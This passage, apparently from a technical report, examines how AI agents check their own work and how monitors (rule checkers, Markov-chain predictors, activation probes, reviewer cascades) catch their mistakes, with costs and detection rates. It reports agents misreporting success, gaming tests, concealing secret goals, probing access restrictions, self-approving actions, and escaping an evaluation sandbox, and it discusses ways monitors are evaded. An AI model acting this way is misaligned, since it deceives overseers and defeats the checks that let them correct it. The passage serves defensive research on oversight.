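Changing the prompt can also reduce overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success, the share of failed solutions that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%, at about twice the cost. In one case, a one-line fix looked plausible but failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still drop the new field.

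Lower estimates are not always better judgements. For GPT, the new prompt lowered estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures, so subtracting a fixed amount from the old estimates would have done much the same. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell more for failures, which suggests that the reviewers had found some of the problems, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

Changing which model reviews the work can matter more than making the reviewer stricter. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad maths problems. Three models then reviewed the same solutions in separate calls, and Gemini revised the ones they rejected.

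| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same Gemini model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Here the self-reviewer was too harsh. It rejected 18 correct answers, and the damage was small only because Gemini kept 15 of them. It changed the other three to wrong answers. The Llama model, which could solve almost none of the problems, did not change any of its final answers.

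With 100 problems, the 6-point gain from self-review could be due to chance, and so could the gap between self-review and gpt-oss-20b. Gpt-oss-20b returned unreadable reviews for 16% of the problems. These counted as approvals, which lowered both of its rejection rates. The experiment cannot show whether gpt-oss-20b did well because of its different training or because it was a better judge of these problems.

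A broader comparison by Lu and colleagues, covering 37 models and nine kinds of task, suggests that a checker helps more when it was trained differently from the model it checks. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If an invoice agent handles 90% of bills correctly and 94% of the bills its check approves are correct, the gain is 4 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were similar to those of the model they were checking, which fits the correlated errors between models described earlier. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from another self-check, possibly because they had already checked their work while solving the problem.

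### Signals from outside the model

An outside signal gives the model information that its own reasoning cannot. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, tested agents in a simulated company that used Odoo, a program for managing sales, stock and accounts. On ten easy tasks, such as creating orders and invoices, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much worse on tasks with many interacting constraints, yet they almost always reported success.

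In one task, the agent had to buy only from American vendors. The database listed each vendor's country, but the agent wrote code that searched vendors' names for words such as "American" and "Northern". Using a field that did not exist would have produced an error message, but this code ran, and Odoo showed no error for the vendors it selected. Coding agents may be especially prone to this mistake because much of their training treats code as successful if it runs and passes its tests.

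Running tests is a good check on software when the tests cover what matters. The equivalent check for a payment is the bank's reply or the supplier's record. But a successful tool call shows only that the bank accepted the payment, and the bank would also accept payment for a bill that still needed another approval.

### Training models to check and report

Training can make self-checking more reliable. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to prove a theorem and then assess its own proof tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had trained that verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier could get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so they trained a second checker to test whether the reported flaws existed. The average quality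 of the verifier's reports, as scored by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

They then rewarded the proof-writing model for both its proof and its self-assessment. Leaving aside a requirement about format, the reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-assessment).

A perfect proof with an accurate, well-argued assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0 if the model rates it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the model correctly explains why it fails. The model therefore scores higher by admitting failure than by hiding it, and highest by finding and fixing the flaws.

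The final model could both write and verify proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90, and mathematicians checked its solutions. This took a great deal of computing, since the model began each problem with 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, making 4,096 assessments before it revised anything. The success depended on human judgements during training, so it does not show that a model can learn to check itself without outside help.

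Another kind of training teaches models to report what they were trying to do. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether the answer was right. They later gave the model a goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal hidden.

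Without the training, the model always denied having a secret goal. With it, the model admitted the goal in nearly every case and falsely claimed to have one no more than 1% of the time. The training made secret goals easier to detect, but the model still pursued them about as often as before. Asking directly about a hidden goal also worked better than asking whether the model had done harm.

The researchers had written each secret goal into the model's instructions, so the model only had to reveal something it had read. An invoice agent that follows an outdated procedure has no sign that anything is wrong, so it has nothing to confess. OpenAI has also trained models to confess after giving an answer. Khullar and colleagues note that confessions implicitly present the work as the model's own, and they found that models are too lenient when work is presented that way.

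### When checking is easier than doing

Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with sudoku, logic puzzles and school maths than with questions that depended on factual or specialist knowledge. A person may have to try many combinations of numbers to solve a sudoku, but can check a finished grid by confirming that no row, column or box repeats a digit. To confirm a historical date from memory, however, a model needs the same knowledge it needed to supply the date.

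Self-checks can be effective when the model has clear rules to check against. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The model then had to check each move in its plan by testing stated conditions, such as whether the block was free to move, and working out the new arrangement. It revised any plan that it judged wrong. The share of correct plans rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, with no outside feedback.

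This result is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues, who asked models for a general review, whereas the block-moving model had a complete list of conditions that were each simple to test. The method was less successful on large delivery problems, where it raised the share of correct plans from 18.9% to 32.8%. It did not help a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, on the block-moving problems.

Checking an invoice's sum or matching its amount to a purchase order takes little judgement. A reader can test each step of a proof separately, but someone still has to notice if a step is missing. It is harder to check whether a plan is wise, because that depends on events that have not happened yet.

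Results can make it easier for an agent to judge its approach, but only if the agent uses them. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an AI research agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method was scoring about 17 and the existing method scored 3,395. Comparing the two scores would have been trivial. Agents in these tests tended to commit to an approach early and blame poor results on settings or too little training time. A reserved check could compare the scores on a schedule, even when the agent doesn't doubt its plan.

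### Self-checks for the invoice agent

A self-check is most justified when the agent has the necessary information but has overlooked it. A reviewer as capable as the agent can read a contract that a simple rule cannot, and it already has access to the relevant e-mails. A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent can also be strict, as it was in Vaid's experiments on cheating. Using the same model is a greater problem when a mistake comes from missing knowledge or a false premise, because the reviewer will probably have the same gap or accept the same premise.

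| Mistake | Likely value of a self-check | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds up a bill incorrectly | Good, though a plain program is more reliable | Maths problems gained more from checking than factual questions did (Lu and colleagues) |
| The agent overlooks a warning that approval is pending | Good if the check lists the fields to inspect | Checking stated conditions one by one improved plans (Bohnet and colleagues) |
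| The agent follows the old $50,000 threshold | Poor unless the check reads the current policy | Models recognised few of their natural mistakes even when shown them as someone else's (Tsui) |
| The agent misjudges whether the consultants did the work | Uncertain | Agents overestimated their success on long tasks (Kaddour and colleagues) |
| The agent hides an instruction to favour one supplier | Poor without special training | Training made a model admit secret goals but not abandon them (Li and colleagues) |

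The evidence comes from maths, software and puzzles, so the company would need to test the self-check on each kind of mistake in real bills. The tests should include mistakes the company's own agent made, because planted mistakes can make a self-check look better or worse than it is.

Whether the check is usable could depend on its false alarm rate. If the self-reviewer in Tanveer's experiment had the same error rates on 1,000 invoices, 10 of them bad, it would stop eight or nine bad ones and about 340 good ones. Gpt-oss-20b would stop five or six bad ones and about 19 good ones. Invoices are probably easier than olympiad problems, so the real numbers should be lower. Still, a company could not choose between the two reviewers from their detection rates alone.

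The company can limit the damage from a wrong objection by letting the self-check hold a payment but not change it. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Tanveer, the model made right answers wrong by revising them. A correct payment held by mistake stays correct, and a clerk or a rule based on the supplier's record can release it.

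## Measured costs of monitoring AI agents and how to divide a compute budget

The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied spent 17 to 48% of their tokens on checking their own answers. Some monitors of AI agents need less than a thousandth of that. The monitors that use the least compute catch only mistakes that someone has described in advance, so a company has to decide which actions need a check that uses more.

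### Rules over a log of events

A program can enforce the rule "no payment without a prior approval" by storing one fact about each bill. Such a program is a state machine, which holds a current state that each event in the agent's log can change. Every bill starts as "not approved" and moves to "approved" when a manager's approval appears in the log. If the agent tries to pay a bill that is still "not approved", the program rejects the payment. To make approvals expire, the program also has to store the time of each one.

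*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) shows that a monitor needs to keep a separate state for each case and distinguish rejected attempts from completed actions. When Ferrando removed the labels that linked approvals to cases, an approval for one case let the agent send a report about another. If one rejected payment puts the monitor into a permanent "violated" state, it will block every later payment, including approved ones.

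Checking such rules takes almost no time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) monitored a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuation flights, and checking the rules took an average of 5.2 microseconds per event. Intercepting the agent's tool calls can take longer than checking the rule. In Ferrando's system, the first monitor added 276 microseconds to each call and eight monitors added 869, although the monitors in that test answered immediately. If the invoice agent spends a minute on each bill and makes five tool calls, one monitor would add about 0.002% to its running time.

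Kekatos and colleagues tested three types of rule on nine attacks and nine legitimate tasks. The rules covered where things may go, when actions may happen and what documents contain.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| One type of rule | 7 | 0 |
| Two types | 3 to 5 | 0 |
| All three types | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| A check on each call with no memory of earlier calls | 6 | 3 |

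With all three types, one attack succeeded if the monitor blocked only definite violations, and none did if it also blocked suspected ones. The check without memory did badly in both columns because it could not tell whether anyone had already given approval. The researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, which favours the rules. The sample is also small, and nine attacks without a miss are consistent with a true miss rate of almost 30%. The researchers also ran 400 randomised scenarios from the same families of attack and again found no misses.

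Refused actions add far more overhead than the microseconds spent on checking. In another 400 simulated runs, the planning program did not know the rules. Without a monitor, it broke them in 77% of runs and always delivered the patient's record. With the monitor, it never broke them but delivered the record in only 85% of runs, because in the others it could not reach a permitted destination. The planner typically needed two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning with the monitor. For an agent, an extra round of planning means running the language model again.

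The researchers also found two ways to bypass their own monitor. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without being checked, and the agent could give itself the approval that the rule required. They fixed the second problem by recording who issued each approval and ignoring any issued by the agent. The invoice agent's rule would also be useless if the agent could edit the approval field.

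### Predicting a violation with a Markov chain

A rule monitor reacts when the agent attempts something forbidden. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tries to warn earlier. A person first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, and each combination of answers becomes a state. The program then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

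Suppose the invoice agent opened the payment form without an approval on 10% of bills. It then went back for the approval in 60% of those cases and paid anyway in the other 40%. The chance of an unapproved payment is therefore 4% when the agent starts a bill and 40% once it has opened the form without an approval. If the company requires at least a 70% chance of staying safe, the monitor intervenes as soon as the form opens, because that chance has fallen to 60%. If the company requires only 30%, the monitor does not intervene.

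For simulated household robots, calculating this probability took about 430 ms per decision. Because the chain does not change during a run, Wang and colleagues could calculate the answer for every state in advance, which cut the time to under 50 ms with up to 32 states. In a driving simulator, the monitor took about 100 ms, and they suggest running it only every 500 to 1,000 ms.

The threshold has a large effect on false alarms. When the monitor required a 30% chance of staying safe, it gave no false alarms on safe drives, but it flagged 75% of them at a 50% threshold and all of them at 70%. At the 30% threshold it gave a warning before every violation, but the average warning time across the seven scenarios ranged from 15.84 seconds to 0.01 seconds, and a 0.01-second warning is too short to be useful.

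The response to an alarm matters too. The table gives results for the household robots when the monitor required a 90% chance of staying safe.

| Response to an alarm | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the task | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it plan again | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Wang and colleagues built each chain from only 30 recorded runs, whereas a formal guarantee of its accuracy would need at least 185. The chain also doesn't account for how an agent reached its current state, though an invoice agent that has already had two payments refused may behave differently from one that reaches the same state for the first time.

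### Probes on a model's activations

Rules and Markov chains both depend on facts that somebody chose in advance. A probe instead learns from examples what to look for inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

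where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The model has already calculated *h*, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, put it at about 0.1% of the main model's computation. That figure is illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

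In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 small classifiers built from logic gates alongside a model, and the server kept 97 to 98% of its normal throughput. The classifiers averaged about 80% accuracy, so accuracy limits these checks more than compute does.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a model reviewer at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe averaged its score over the whole text, while the paper's preferred design used the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens.

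| Detector | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long texts missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The long texts had an average length of more than 900,000 tokens, so a short attack hardly changed an averaging probe's result. An agent that works for days also produces very long records, so an averaging probe would probably have the same problem there. The preferred probe matched the reviewer on short attacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed twice as many disguised attacks.

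Probes also do worse when false alarms have to be rare. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that at a 1% false alarm rate, probes caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught about 55%. The probes used about a million times less computation.

Probes may have an advantage when an agent's actions and written reasoning look innocent. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports that three open models gamed tests instead of doing the task in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its researchers used simple made-up code examples to identify a pattern of activations that accompanies such cheating. Probes for that pattern caught cases that a language model missed when reading the agents' reasoning. Goodfire considers it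 too slow and too expensive to have a second model review everything, and cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts as an example of the scale.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, found no such advantage. A small model learned to exploit a bug planted in the program that graded its arithmetic. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks on the output. The model had learned only obvious cheats, so this result is compatible with the earlier one. A fair test has to compare the probe with a good monitor that reads only the agent's visible history, which is how *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets up its comparisons.

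A probe might help if the invoice agent split a bill to avoid a review, since the agent may represent this internally as evasion. It would probably not help with the outdated $50,000 threshold, which the agent treats as correct, and the agent does not need one to find a wrong account number. To use a probe, the company needs access to the model's activations, which it usually will not have if it rents the model from another company.

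### Separate classifiers and model reviewers

A separate classifier is a smaller model that reads the text, so the company can run it without access to the agent's activations. Cunningham and colleagues list classifiers that cost about 0.6, 2, 9 and 25% as much as the model they protect. In an earlier Anthropic setup, Claude 3.5 Haiku screened the traffic of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also added about 25% to the cost. Retraining only the last layer of the main model as a classifier would add about 4%, though this figure is also illustrative.

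Classifiers can be much cheaper than that if they do one narrow job. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model on records of agents' runs, some of which contained cheating. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 83% of the cheating, while a language model that read the same information caught 71% and cost about ten thousand times as much per run. Across all thresholds, the two were about equally good. However, the small model was trained on runs from the same collection it was tested on, and a company with a new agent has no such collection.

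A model reviewer can apply a written policy to a kind of case it has never met, but it has to read the case and write a judgement. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives the cost of reviewing one run as, in simplified form,

cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written × number of judgements).

How much the reviewer reads depends heavily on how often it rereads the record. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A reviewer that reads each step once, without the earlier ones, reads 100,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole record after every step reads 5.05 million. Rereading it after every tenth step takes 550,000 tokens, but the agent may take up to nine more steps before the reviewer checks a bad one. Storing the processed text between reviews reduces the compute needed for rereading.

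A reviewer can sometimes read less without doing worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. When the developers included those, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

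### What a cascade costs and catches

A cascade uses a low-compute check to decide which cases a more compute-intensive check examines. Suppose a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the invoice agent and flags 2% of bills. A model reviewer, which uses 50% as much compute per bill as the agent, examines the flagged bills and a random 5% of the rest. It therefore examines 2% + 5% × 98%, or 6.9% of bills, which adds 6.9% × 50%, or about 3.5%, to the agent's compute. Including the probe, the two checks add just under 3.6%.

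If the probe flags 80% of bad bills and the reviewer recognises 90% of the bad bills it examines, reviewing the flagged bills catches 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all bad bills. Reviewing a random 5% of the unflagged bills catches another 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.9%, which brings the cascade's total to about 73%.

| Arrangement | Compute added | Bad bills caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer examines every bill | 50% | 90% |
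| Reviewer examines a random 7% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Reviewer examines only flagged bills | 1.1% | 72% |
| Reviewer examines flagged bills and 5% of the rest | 3.6% | 73% |

This assumes that the reviewer is equally good at catching the bad bills the probe flags and those it misses. If all the bad bills the reviewer misses are ones the probe also misses, the cascade catches 80.5%. If they are all ones the probe flags, it catches 71%. Shared weaknesses are fairly harmless here because almost every detection requires both monitors to succeed on the same bill. They do more harm if the reviewer examines every bill and either monitor can stop a payment alone. That arrangement catches 98% of bad bills if the monitors fail independently, but only 90% if the probe misses every bad bill that the reviewer misses. It also delays payment of every sound bill that the probe wrongly flags.

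The random sample is there to reveal what the probe misses. It uses about two thirds of the added compute and adds less than one percentage point to the detection rate. At 1,440 bills a day, of which 1% are bad, the probe misses about three bad bills a day, and the sample catches one of them roughly every eight days. Without the sample, the company could learn about the probe's mistakes only from complaints or audits.

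Cascades have saved a lot of compute in tests. Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a slightly lower error rate than Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the compute, though the uncertainty ranges for the two error rates overlapped. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a smaller saving, with equal performance for a third to a half of the compute.

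A cascade can do better than its strongest monitor does alone. Cunningham and colleagues also saw this effect and think it happens because the two monitors make different mistakes, so the one that uses less compute clears many sound cases that the other would have wrongly flagged. In the experiments by Kramár and colleagues, sending more cases to the reviewer eventually increased the error.

Anthropic's coding reviewer is a cascade. A model runs a quick yes-or-no check on every action that is not on a list of safe ones, then reasons at length about the actions it flags.

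| Stage | Sound actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms but also released about 11% of the bad actions that the quick check had caught. The roughly 89% it kept is close to the 90% in the invented example. The test included only 52 real overreaching actions, so the miss rates are rough.

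A supplier who finds wording that the probe never flags can exploit this arrangement, because the reviewer will see bills that use it only in the random sample. The 73% figure therefore applies to mistakes, not to fraud by someone who has studied the probe.

### Checking before or after the action

Any of these monitors can hold an action until it has reached a verdict, or let the action go ahead and check it later. A blocking check delays every action it examines. A check after the fact delays nothing, but the damage may already have happened. The reviewer uses the same compute either way, so the choice depends on the other costs. Blocking is worthwhile if

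*p* × *d* × *L* > *w* + *f* × *c*,

where *p* is the chance that an action is bad, *d* is the detection rate, *L* is the loss that a later check could not undo, *w* is the cost of waiting, *f* is the false alarm rate and *c* is the cost of one false alarm.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, the check catches 90% of bad payments, and the company loses $5,000 that it cannot recover on a typical bad payment. Blocking each payment until the check finishes then prevents an expected loss of $4.50 per payment. If waiting costs one cent, and 2% of payments cause a false alarm that takes $3 of a clerk's time, blocking costs seven cents per payment, so the company should block. If the agent is only drafting an e-mail that a clerk will read before sending, the loss might be $1. At the same rates, blocking would prevent an expected loss of about a tenth of a cent per e-mail, so a later check is enough.

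Anthropic similarly lets its coding agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review and reverse those edits. The reviewer must first approve commands and actions outside the project, unless a narrow rule allows them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's internal safety reviewer sometimes runs while the user is already reading the answer, so the user doesn't have to wait.

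False alarms from a blocking check add up over a long job. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a job with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. If each one ended the job, more than half of such jobs would fail. Anthropic's agent instead learns why the reviewer blocked the action and tries another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks a person. Without this limit, the agent could keep trying until it found an action that the reviewer wrongly allowed.

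The company also has to decide what happens if the monitor doesn't answer in time. Ferrando distinguishes between fail-open, which lets the action proceed, and fail-closed, which blocks it. Payments should fail closed, because otherwise anyone who can overload the monitor can get payments through unchecked. *Watchdogs and Oracles* warns that a language model may be too slow for driving or surgery, but paying an invoice can usually wait a few seconds.

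Besides speed, later checks have the advantage of more information. For example, a nightly check could compare the whole day's payments and find a bill that an agent had split to stay under the review threshold.

### Where the next unit of compute should go

The number of bad payments that get through equals the agent's mistakes multiplied by the share the monitors miss. Halving either has the same effect, so extra compute should go where it produces the larger proportional reduction. Suppose the agent makes 10 bad payments per 1,000 bills and the cascade misses 27% of them. The table compares ways to use another 5% of the agent's compute. The effects are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

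| Use of the extra compute | Assumed effect | Bad payments that get through, per 1,000 bills |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.7 |
| More work by the agent | The agent makes 9 mistakes instead of 10 | 2.4 |
| More reviews | The probe flags 12% of bills and catches 95% of bad ones | 1.4 |
| A different monitor | It catches 60% of what the cascade misses | 1.1 |
| Tests of the monitor | None until somebody fixes what the tests reveal | 2.7 at first |

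If an agent's mistakes come from too little effort, the compute should go to the agent rather than a monitor. Claude-Fable-5, for example, did far better on Benchek and colleagues' accounting tasks with a larger compute budget. An agent on a small budget mainly needs more time to work, because a monitor can hold its bad payments but cannot process the bills.

A stronger monitor is the better choice if the current one had the right information but misjudged it. The company should test the stronger monitor on those cases before paying for it, because a more expensive model is not always a better monitor. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% of short attacks, while the cheaper Flash missed 8.6%. Pro gave fewer false alarms, but in cascades Flash did better at every cost level.

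If the monitor misses the same cases every time it runs, the company needs a different one, since repeated votes by the same monitor soon stop helping. Ferrando tested one monitor that checked approvals and timing and another that checked the content and destination of reports. Each alone let two of six unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all six because they read different information, and they blocked none of the 28 safe requests.

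Testing should come first when the company does not know its monitor's miss rate, or when the monitor or the agent has just changed. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which the safety company Apollo Research looked for attacks that Anthropic's coding reviewer missed. After Anthropic fixed the weaknesses, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Tests can also reveal false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues generated random legitimate tasks and found that one rule had refused all 33 tasks of a certain kind because it looked up approvals under the wrong name.

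Testing a monitor takes little compute because the company can replay recorded bad payments without running the agent again. A thousand tests would use as much compute as processing 500 bills. Running them once a month would add about 1% to the agent's compute, and each run would measure a miss rate of 27% to within about three percentage points. Finding a thousand realistic bad payments is harder than running the tests.

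Some monitoring can even save compute. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses probes to stop agents' runs that are going to fail anyway. It gives the number of runs after which the savings have repaid the initial cost as

*N* = *C* / (*sR* − *M*),

where *C* is the cost of collecting data and training the probes, *R* the cost of an average run, *s* the share of that cost which early stopping saves, and *M* the cost of monitoring one run. If the training costs as much as 2,000 bills, early stopping saves 5% and monitoring costs 0.1%, *N* is about 40,800 bills, or four weeks of the invoice agent's work. If early stopping saves no more than the monitoring costs, the company never recovers its investment.

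### How large the reserve should be

A fixed reserve protects the reviewer when the agent is busy, but a cascade makes it hard to choose the reserve's size. At 60 bills an hour, the reviewer examines about four and needs two units of compute, where one unit processes one bill. At the end of the quarter, when there are 120 bills an hour, it would need about four units. If a large supplier also changes its invoice format and the probe starts to flag 20% of bills, the reviewer has to examine 24% of all bills, which takes more than 14 units.

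A company that had reserved five units could review only 10 of those 29 bills an hour, and the rest would wait. The company should fix the probe's threshold in advance and accept the delayed payments. Raising the threshold until the flagged bills fit the reserve would cut checking just when something unusual is happening, which would turn the reserve back into best-effort checking.

If it reserves 14 units instead, about 12 of them are idle on a normal night. It can use those for work it can drop at any moment, such as testing the monitor or reviewing an extra sample of old payments. Lending them to the agent is riskier, because the agent may be in the middle of a payment when the reviewer needs the capacity back. Aircraft designers who use fixed ARINC 653 windows give up this flexibility in return for predictable timing.

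The right monitoring budget can also change over time. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, an overhead of about 19% on everything else. It often starts a new product with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of reviewer compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. An invoice company could likewise review every bill in the agent's first month, at 50% overhead, and use the results to train the probe and set its threshold.

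## Reports from companies that monitor AI agents in use

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write code, and some agents can read the code of the safeguards that limit them. OpenAI therefore has a language model read what the agents have done and send suspicious cases to people. The company described this system in March 2026 and has since reported a serious gap in its monitoring, the compute a newer system uses, and a new design. Anthropic and Transluce, a research organisation, have published measurements of narrower problems.

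### A reviewer for finished sessions

The main reviewer in March was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. It reviewed 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, including the agents' written reasoning and tool calls. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that it reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. A harmful action in the first minute of a six-hour session could therefore go unnoticed for about six and a half hours. OpenAI hoped to shorten the delay and eventually check some actions before they happen.

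Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which covers cases such as an agent coherently pursuing a hidden goal. About 1,000 sessions reached the moderate level, many of them attacks that OpenAI had staged to test the system. If the total was 20 million, there was one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions, or about seven a day, which a small team can investigate. The 0.1% of sessions that went unmonitored, mostly on unusual or local set-ups, would then number about 20,000, or twenty for every moderate alert.

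The alerts led to some fixes. One agent tried several ways around an access restriction before complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

As Tarre notes, OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the reviewer's miss rate on real traffic. OpenAI says the reviewer flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. But if there were 30 such incidents, a monitor that misses almost 10% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. The true miss rate could also be higher, because the incidents that employees notice are probably easier to detect. The reviewer also got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real work in several respects.

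### The newest model as its own reviewer

When an OpenAI researcher presented the system online, a reader objected that the newest model was monitoring itself and could choose not to report hidden goals if it ever began to pursue them. The researcher agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure whether its models collude. The researcher still favoured the strongest models as the main reviewers, partly because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. Several monitors, some of them older models, read every session.

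The reply is reasonable for the misbehaviour OpenAI had seen. When an agent misbehaves because it is eager to finish its own task, another copy of the model has little reason to hide the misbehaviour, and a reviewer that starts a new conversation should be less prone to self-attribution bias. The reply is weaker if training has given every copy the same goal, because the reviewer would share the agent's goal and a lack of alerts would look the same as good behaviour.

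Older models are a partial remedy. They were trained differently, but they come from the same company, and Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same developer. Another participant doubted that older models would save money, because recent models are among the cheapest per token that OpenAI has made, and warned that small models trained to imitate a larger one might inherit its faults. An older reviewer helps more if it can raise an alert on its own than if other reviewers can outvote it.

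A third reader asked how OpenAI tests the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher expected the monitor to catch an agent while it was planning such an attack, because the plan should appear in the agent's written reasoning. That defence may weaken, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that written reasoning will probably become harder to monitor.

### The evaluation that nobody monitored

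In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI made that estimate when it already knew what had happened, so it may be optimistic. But the immediate gap was that some traffic was not monitored, which even a perfect monitor would not have fixed. The 99.9% figure from March applied only to internal coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses safeguard coverage in internal evaluations as a separate part of its explanation.

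An outside estimate suggests that other work also lacked monitoring coverage. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research estimated how much of OpenAI's agent traffic was eligible for monitoring up to July. The table adds the share of all bad actions a monitor would catch if it detected 90% of those it read and if bad actions were equally common in monitored and unmonitored work.

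| Traffic | Eligible for monitoring | Share of all bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest models, low estimate | 75% | 67.5% |
| Strongest models, high estimate | 94% | 84.6% |
| Internal Codex coding agents | 99.2% | 89.3% |

At 75% coverage, replacing this monitor with one that detects 99% of bad actions would raise the overall share of bad actions caught only to about 74%. Extending the original monitor to 94% of traffic would raise it to about 85%. The percentage of traffic covered also doesn't show which work goes unmonitored. A hacking test might account for much of a company's risk even if it is a tiny part of its traffic.

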